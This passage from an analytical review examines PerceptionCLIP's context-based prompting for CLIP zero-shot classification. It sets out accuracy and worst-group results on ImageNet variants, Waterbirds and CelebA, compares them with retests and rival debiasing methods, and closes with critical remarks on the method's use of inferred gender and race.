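The main accuracy tests used ViT-B/16 on 11 datasets. Five are ImageNet and its variants: newly collected photos (V2), artistic renditions (R), photos chosen because they mislead classifiers (A), and sketches. The other six cover special subjects: birds (CUB200), satellite images (EuroSAT), places, flowers, food and pets. The table shows An and colleagues' results in per cent. The stronger baseline is the 80-template ensemble for the ImageNet sets and, for the others, a template that names the subject, such as "a centered satellite photo of {class}". For the random-strings column, An and colleagues replaced the attribute words with random characters of the same length and averaged five runs.

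| Test set | Plain prompt | Stronger baseline | Random strings | PerceptionCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.72 | 68.32 | 67.59 | 68.80 |
| ImageNetV2 | 60.85 | 61.93 | 61.27 | 62.32 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.99 | 77.71 | 75.53 | 78.38 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.80 | 49.95 | 49.74 | 51.39 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.16 | 48.26 | 47.63 | 49.10 |
| CUB200 | 56.07 | 56.32 | 56.68 | 57.08 |
| EuroSAT | 51.44 | 54.94 | 53.58 | 59.23 |
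| Places365 | 38.93 | 38.93 | 39.98 | 40.92 |
| Flowers102 | 67.73 | 70.99 | 71.41 | 72.86 |
| Food101 | 88.24 | 88.72 | 88.89 | 89.19 |
| Oxford Pets | 88.25 | 89.04 | 88.35 | 90.38 |

PerceptionCLIP came first on every dataset. It led the stronger baseline by 0.39 to 1.44 points on the ImageNet sets and by 0.47 to 4.29 on the others. A half-point lead is within the range of differences between laboratories. *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025) reports 68.57% for the 80 templates on ImageNet with the same backbone. Against that figure, PerceptionCLIP's lead falls from 0.48 points to 0.23, although the 2025 paper also reports a higher figure for the plain prompt, 66.92%.

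EuroSAT shows the largest gain, but its results are also the least stable. With random strings, its accuracy had a spread of 2.34 points across the five runs, compared with less than half a point on every other dataset. Adding GPT-4's attributes to the satellite template gave an accuracy of 59.20%. An and colleagues compare this with 51.44% for the plain prompt, a gain of 7.76 points, but the gain over the satellite template alone is 4.26 points.

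The results for single attributes give mixed support to the theory. The best attribute was "tool" on ImageNet-Sketch, with values such as pencil and pen, and "art" on ImageNet-R. Both describe what distinguishes those pictures. On ImageNet, the best was the vague "condition", at 68.39%, slightly above the 80 templates. It is hard to see what context CLIP could have recognised from words like "nice" and "weird", and averaging several texts seems a better explanation for the gain.

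### How much the words contribute

Averaged over the five ImageNet sets, PerceptionCLIP gained 2.89 points over the plain prompt, and random strings gained 1.25, or 43% of that. An and colleagues measured the effect of temperature separately, using four attributes and ClassAttr. Raising it from 1 to 3 added 0.07 to 0.26 points, averaging 0.17, or 6% of the total gain. The remaining 1.47 points, about half the total, came from using real words. This breakdown is approximate, partly because the best ImageNet result used three attributes rather than four.

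On the specialised sets, PerceptionCLIP raised accuracy by an average of 1.79 points over the template that names the subject, while random strings produced no average gain. The random strings lowered accuracy on EuroSAT and Oxford Pets, and on the other four sets they produced 39% of PerceptionCLIP's gain.

In a related method, GPT-3 describes each class, as in "waffle, which has a round shape". Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) had already questioned whether the content of these descriptions helps. In *Waffling around for Performance*, they replaced the descriptions with random words and characters. On eight datasets with ViT-B/32, average accuracy was 57.34% for plain CLIP, 58.56% with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57% with the random text. They also tried using only the best-fitting description of each class instead of averaging over all of them. Over 11 datasets, this lowered accuracy from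 56.05% to 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP. They concluded that averaging was the main cause of the gains.

An and colleagues reply that random text gives their method only about half the benefit of correct or self-inferred context. They also point out that Roth and colleagues found that naming the general subject of a dataset, such as "food", helped, and that this is closer to context than to a description of a class. Adding such words to plain CLIP raised the eight-dataset average to 58.96%. The reply is fair and fits the breakdown above, but in making it An and colleagues also concede that much of the improvement does not come from context.

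Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025), in *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, found that averaging also helps SigLIP 2, a newer model that, like CLIP, matches images and texts. Averaging seven templates gave 85.03% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 84.53% for the best single template. The average included "a origami {class name}", which scored only 79.94% alone. Picking the class with the single best-fitting text, out of eight templates per class, gave 83.87%. Like Roth and colleagues' result, this suggests that relying on one best-fitting text is worse than averaging. It may also explain why PerceptionCLIP did better with a higher temperature, which spreads the weight over more contexts.

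Replacing the attribute words with random strings shows that real words help, but not that CLIP has to estimate which of them fit the picture. Testing that would require the same attribute prompts with equal weight for every context. An and colleagues' published comparison covers only temperatures of 1 and 3, which generally still weight contexts unequally.

Later studies suggest that CLIP can use descriptions if they suit the images. In *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024) put the class name in only one prompt per class, so that random text could no longer help by varying the wording around the name. They used labelled images to select descriptions that distinguished similar classes. With ViT-B/32, five descriptions per class raised accuracy on EuroSAT from 40.92% to 49.89%, whereas five chosen in the same way from random text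 gave 40.82%. On ImageNet, the real descriptions added only 0.70 points.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* that removing the class name from prompts with GPT-3's descriptions lowered ImageNet accuracy from 59.5% to 15.5%. Another of their tests is closer to PerceptionCLIP. They used unlabelled images to find words typical of a whole dataset, then put those words in prompts such as "a cartoon photo of a {class}". With RN50, this raised accuracy over "a photo of a {class}" from 56.20% to 59.29% on ImageNet-R, and from 33.30% to 35.31% on ImageNet-Sketch. They compared an average of five such prompts with one plain prompt and had no random control for this test, so part of the gain may again come from averaging. The result still independently supports the idea that fitting context helps, at least when the context applies to the whole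 dataset.

### Wording and the choice of settings

PerceptionCLIP is sensitive to the order of the attributes and the choice of synonyms. In An and colleagues' tests, reversing the order changed accuracy by 0.13 to 0.18 points on the four ImageNet variants, about as much as changing the temperature did. One order gave the highest accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, and the other did so on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

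Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how wording affects image search. They ran 190 queries on about a million video frames, using several CLIP models trained on data other than OpenAI's. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the top results considerably, and even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. Wording should affect classification less, because the same change applies to every class and much of its effect cancels out.

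An and colleagues also chose the temperature and the strongest attributes using the same images they used for the final scores. This favours PerceptionCLIP over the 80 templates, which are fixed. It also favours real words over random strings, because they selected attributes by how well the real words did and averaged the random-string scores over five runs.

The resulting bias is probably a few tenths of a point on ImageNet, where using two, three or four attributes changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points. That is too little to explain the gain of 3.59 points over the plain prompt on ImageNet-A, but it could account for much of the 0.48-point lead over the 80 templates on ImageNet. The choice of temperature doesn't fully explain the lead over the templates, because at a temperature of 1 the four-attribute version still beat them on all five ImageNet sets, by 0.17 to 1.22 points. An and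 colleagues mention that users could choose the temperature on a separate validation set, and choosing the attributes the same way would remove the bias.

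## Tests on the groups where CLIP does worst

Average accuracy can rise even if the model does no better on rare, misleading pictures, so An and colleagues also measured worst-group accuracy on two standard test sets, each with a known spurious feature.

### Birds on backgrounds and the hair of celebrities

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds from one photo collection onto land or water scenes from another. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, with 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The rest show 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

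CelebA has more than 200,000 photos, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, with gender as the spurious feature. Blond men are the smallest group, and Sarridis and colleagues note that classifiers typically do worst on them.

An and colleagues compared PerceptionCLIP with plain prompts. On Waterbirds, they tested the list of two backgrounds and the longer list with nine more settings. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

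| Waterbirds | Plain prompt | Two backgrounds | Longer list |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 16.07 (90.47) | 16.07 (88.78) | 35.71 (90.32) |
| ViT-B/32 | 47.28 (87.34) | 66.07 (89.80) | 60.33 (78.60) |
| ViT-B/16 | 26.79 (87.34) | 16.07 (82.98) | 41.07 (85.80) |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.64 (90.55) | 44.94 (86.44) | 61.12 (87.74) |

With every backbone, the longer list raised worst-group accuracy by 13 to 20 points and lowered average accuracy, though the drop was slight with RN50.

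The results for the short list are harder to reconcile with the theory. "On land" and "on water" are the two contexts that cause the trouble, so naming them should help most. Doing so helped ViT-B/32 a lot, made almost no difference to RN50 and ViT-L/14, and made ViT-B/16 worse by more than 10 points. Much of the benefit for the other models came from adding phrases like "on a branch" and "with human".

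Averaging over more prompts partly explained the gains on ordinary test sets and could also explain those on the worst groups, but there is some evidence against this. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP's 80 standard templates on Waterbirds with five image-and-text models. Compared with a plain prompt, ensembling the templates raised average accuracy from 84.1% to 89.7%, but worst-group accuracy went from 36.7% to 36.2%. So averaging over more prompts doesn't seem to be enough to improve accuracy on the worst group. An and colleagues didn't publish Waterbirds accuracy for a random-string control, which would have tested this directly.

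On CelebA, they added gender, then age, then race.

| CelebA | Plain prompt | Gender | Gender, age | Gender, age, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 73.87 (81.05) | 80.44 (85.10) | 84.98 (87.71) | 82.51 (85.55) |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.82 (80.73) | 76.70 (79.89) | 78.06 (82.82) | 75.94 (82.02) |
| ViT-B/16 | 62.01 (75.16) | 65.13 (75.27) | 65.52 (75.81) | 69.18 (77.17) |
| ViT-L/14 | 77.36 (86.98) | 74.31 (80.30) | 79.06 (82.26) | 80.84 (83.04) |

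With ViT-L/14, using gender as the only contextual attribute narrowed the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 9.61 to 5.99 points, but only because average accuracy fell more than worst-group accuracy did. The paper's headline results, also with ViT-L/14, are reductions in this same gap of 19 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.48 points on Waterbirds but only 3.48 on CelebA, where more than half of the reduction came from a drop in average accuracy.

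In the abstract of the workshop version, An and colleagues report a larger gain on Waterbirds, of 24.8 points for the worst group and 3.3 points on average. They do not name the backbone, and no result in the conference paper matches those two figures.

### Counting the images behind the scores

An and colleagues ran both tests on the training splits, according to an appendix, and their example commands for Waterbirds confirm this. PerceptionCLIP doesn't train on these images, so it couldn't have memorised them. But the researchers also used the same images to pick the best temperature for each dataset. The smallest Waterbirds group, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images, so each one changes the group's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points.

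Many of the scores correspond to fractions of 56. Plain ViT-L/14's 44.64% is 25 out of 56, and ViT-B/16's drop from 26.79% to 16.07% is from 15 correct pictures to 9. A difference of six pictures is weak evidence that the short list lowers accuracy, and the gains measured on this group are also uncertain.

The best-known result, a worst-group accuracy of 61.12%, can't come from the waterbirds on land, because 34 correct pictures would give 60.71% and 35 would give 62.50%. Another group had become the worst, so PerceptionCLIP must have classified at least 35 of the waterbirds on land correctly, at least ten more than plain CLIP. It therefore did improve on this group, though the size of the improvement is imprecise.

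The new worst group was very probably waterbirds on water, since 646 correct out of that group's 1,057 images is 61.12%. Landbirds on land could also give that percentage, but they make up almost three-quarters of the split, and such a low score on them would have kept the average below 72%. The same reasoning applies to the short list, where 44.94% is 475 of 1,057.

It is odd that the errors moved to waterbirds on water, because the background ought to make these birds easier to recognise. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025), which proposes another remedy, reports that plain CLIP's accuracy on this group ranged from 68.85% to 94.39% across several vision transformers. Those results come from different images, but they suggest that PerceptionCLIP made ViT-L/14 worse at recognising waterbirds on water and better at recognising those on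 land. The prompts seem to have reduced the model's dependence on the background, but also to have shifted its answers towards "landbird" in some settings.

Part of the fall in average accuracy is expected. The background matches the bird so often in the training split that any method relying less on it will misclassify some images that the background would have helped it get right. The average might not fall at all on a test set with balanced backgrounds.

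### A retest by another group

Lu, Chai and Wang (2025) retested PerceptionCLIP in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models*, along with several rival methods and their own, TIE. They added three test sets that An and colleagues had not used. The table shows their worst-group results in per cent, with averages in brackets. TIE* is the version of TIE that, like PerceptionCLIP, has to work out the spurious feature from the image.

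| Test set and model | Plain CLIP | PerceptionCLIP | TIE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, RN50 | 35.36 (80.64) | 48.21 (91.51) | 34.11 (81.19) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.37 (68.48) | 59.78 (82.50) | 61.24 (76.91) |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.93 (83.72) | 54.12 (86.74) | 61.60 (78.98) |
| CelebA, RN50 | 69.69 (81.58) | 80.22 (85.17) | 75.30 (81.70) |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.89 (84.27) | 76.46 (80.32) | 82.61 (85.10) |
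| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.35 (81.20) | 78.70 (81.41) | 81.98 (84.27) |
| Skin lesions, BiomedCLIP | 42.21 (70.21) | 41.55 (52.74) | 61.11 (71.68) |
| COVID-19 X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 44.83 (61.81) | 48.84 (56.87) | 50.22 (61.08) |
| Satellite images, ViT-L/14 | 18.06 (26.02) | 12.61 (17.70) | 19.84 (26.65) |

PerceptionCLIP seemed to do well on Waterbirds, where it raised the worst group's score by 13 to 22 points and also raised the averages. On CelebA, its worst-group score was the highest of any method with RN50 but lower than plain CLIP's with ViT-B/32.

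The Waterbirds rows, however, probably compare PerceptionCLIP on the training split with plain CLIP on the test split, which wouldn't be a fair comparison. PerceptionCLIP's three worst-group scores all match groups in the training split (27 of 56, 110 of 184 and 572 of 1,057 images). Plain CLIP's scores don't match that split. With RN50 and ViT-L/14, they equal 227 and 205 out of 642, and the test split has 642 waterbirds on each background. Lu and colleagues most likely ran An and colleagues' code with its training-split setting left on.

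Lu and colleagues' PerceptionCLIP scores are more comparable with An and colleagues' plain-CLIP scores, which also come from the training split. Using those as the baseline, the gain in worst-group accuracy shrinks from 22 points to about 9 with ViT-L/14 and from 18 to about 13 with ViT-B/32, but grows from 13 to 32 with RN50. Average accuracy with the two vision transformers falls instead of rising. If both teams used the same CLIP weights, as this calculation assumes, the retest still supports an improvement on Waterbirds, but the published differences don't measure its size.

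PerceptionCLIP's worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the prompts describe the background. When Lu and colleagues tried two other phrasings with ViT-B/32, it dropped from 59.78% to 46.20% with one and 23.37% with the other, both below the 47.28% that An and colleagues measured for plain prompts. It is also unclear which wording the main retest used. Lu and colleagues write in their main text that they gave each method its authors' own prompts where these exist, but their appendix describes a common set for all methods.

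### Skin lesions, X-rays and satellite images

The three new test sets are closer to uses where errors would matter. The skin-lesion set tests whether a model can separate benign from malignant lesions. Coloured patches appear in some of the benign photos but none of the malignant ones, so a model can learn to treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. The X-ray set tests pneumonia detection, and the spurious feature is the patient's gender. Ordinary CLIP scored 0% on the worst group in this specialised setting, so Lu and colleagues used BiomedCLIP, a version trained on scientific images and their captions.

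PerceptionCLIP did not help on skin lesions, where average accuracy fell by 17 points to 52.74%, close to guessing between two classes. On X-rays, it raised worst-group accuracy by 4 points but lowered average accuracy by about 5. TIE* did better on both sets, but its worst-group accuracy of 50.22% on X-rays is also far too low for clinical use.

The satellite set has 62 classes of place, such as airports and solar farms, and groups the images by continent. PerceptionCLIP lowered both average and worst-group accuracy on this set, though it had a gain on EuroSAT, where the contexts were the image's source and condition, which leave visible traces. Whether a car park is in Europe or the Americas is much harder to see from above, so CLIP's estimate of the context may have been little more than noise.

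### Moving the image instead of the text

Lu and colleagues attribute these failures to PerceptionCLIP changing only the text. They argue that this can misalign the text and image vectors and introduces randomness, which sometimes helps and sometimes hurts.

TIE adjusts the image vector. It starts from a text such as "a photo with a water background", whose vector, scaled to length one, is $v_a$. It then measures how far the images with that background extend in this direction on average, $\lambda_a$, and subtracts that amount from each of them:

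$$h \leftarrow h-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}[\langle h,v_a\rangle].$$

Here $h$ is the image vector. Images with the same background all move by the same amount, so their relative positions don't change. Lu and colleagues prove that such a shift is optimal in a simplified model where class and background occupy separate dimensions.

The contrast between changing the image and changing the text is smaller than it sounds. If $t_y$ is the text vector for class $y$, the new score is

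$$\langle h-\lambda_a v_a,\,t_y\rangle=\langle h,t_y\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,t_y\rangle .$$

TIE therefore subtracts a fixed penalty from each class's score, with a larger penalty for classes whose names lie closer to the words for the background. When the background is water, the penalty is presumably larger for "waterbird" than for "landbird". One could apply the same correction without changing the image vector. TIE does better on most test sets in Lu and colleagues' results, but those results don't establish that misalignment causes PerceptionCLIP's failures.

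The basic form of TIE requires each image's true background. TIE* instead uses CLIP to choose the best-fitting background description, an approach Lu and colleagues base on An and colleagues' finding that CLIP can infer such features. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, wrong choices lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.82%, the result with true backgrounds, to 61.60%. PerceptionCLIP also relies on CLIP's ability to infer these features, but depends less on any single inference.

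Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*, reached 83.33% on the same test with a method called DAT. It keeps a set of example images for each group and lowers a group's score if the new image lies far from that group's examples. On Waterbirds it uses 56 examples per group, which for waterbirds on land is every image in the training split. DAT doesn't train CLIP, but it needs images with known classes, which PerceptionCLIP's classifier does not. The paper's comparison tables repeat Lu and colleagues' figures for plain CLIP and PerceptionCLIP instead of retesting them, so any mix-up of splits in those figures would carry over.

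### Knowing what to name

Like PerceptionCLIP, TIE and DAT need someone to name the spurious feature. This is easy for Waterbirds, but in a hospital someone would first have to notice that coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. If the list of contexts omits the patch, the method can't directly correct for it.

*Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2023) introduces RoboShot, which prompts a language model for the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes and removes those differences from the image vector. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Waterbirds, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy to 45.17% with ViT-L/14 but lowered it to 26.61% with RN50.

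Two methods from 2025 avoid naming the feature. For each picture, Ye and colleagues' SAGE chooses the template, out of 80, that produces the largest difference between the highest and lowest class scores. With ViT-L/14, this raised worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 47.8% on Waterbirds and from 74.0% to 83.9% on CelebA. Wu and Cai's SegDebias must be told only what to look at, such as the bird or the hair. It outlines that region and alters the rest of the picture until it matches every class equally well. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3% to 71.6% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.6% on CelebA. Wu and Cai also tried blanking out the background, which gave only 56.5% on Waterbirds. Pictures with a blank background are unusual for CLIP, but this result suggests that some of the birds are hard to recognise in any setting.

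Neither paper tested PerceptionCLIP, and scores from different papers are hard to compare. For plain ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, Lu and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 31.93%, Ye and colleagues 27.6%, and Wu and Cai 45.3%. When Ye and colleagues reran TIE*, they got 39.1% rather than 61.60%. Averages can also differ because the dataset's creators, according to its Hugging Face page, weight the test groups by their share of the training split, and not everyone does so.

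The contextual attributes are more sensitive on CelebA. To decide whether someone is blond, PerceptionCLIP has CLIP estimate how likely the person is to be female, or to fit one of three race labels ("white skin", "dark skin" and "asian"). In an ethics statement, An and colleagues acknowledge that the attributes are sensitive, call them examples within their analysis, and say that they attach no significance to them "beyond their technical utility".

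The statement covers An and colleagues' intentions but not what could go wrong in use. CLIP may guess gender or race wrongly, and may do so more often for some people than for others. The CelebA groups combine only hair colour and gender, so the published scores can't show whether the method works equally well for people of different races. The technical benefit of naming race is also doubtful. Adding it to gender and age raised the scores of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 by 2 to 4 points but lowered those of RN50 and ViT-B/32 by more than 2 points each. The highest worst-group accuracy in the CelebA tests, 84.98% with RN50, came from prompts that left race out.
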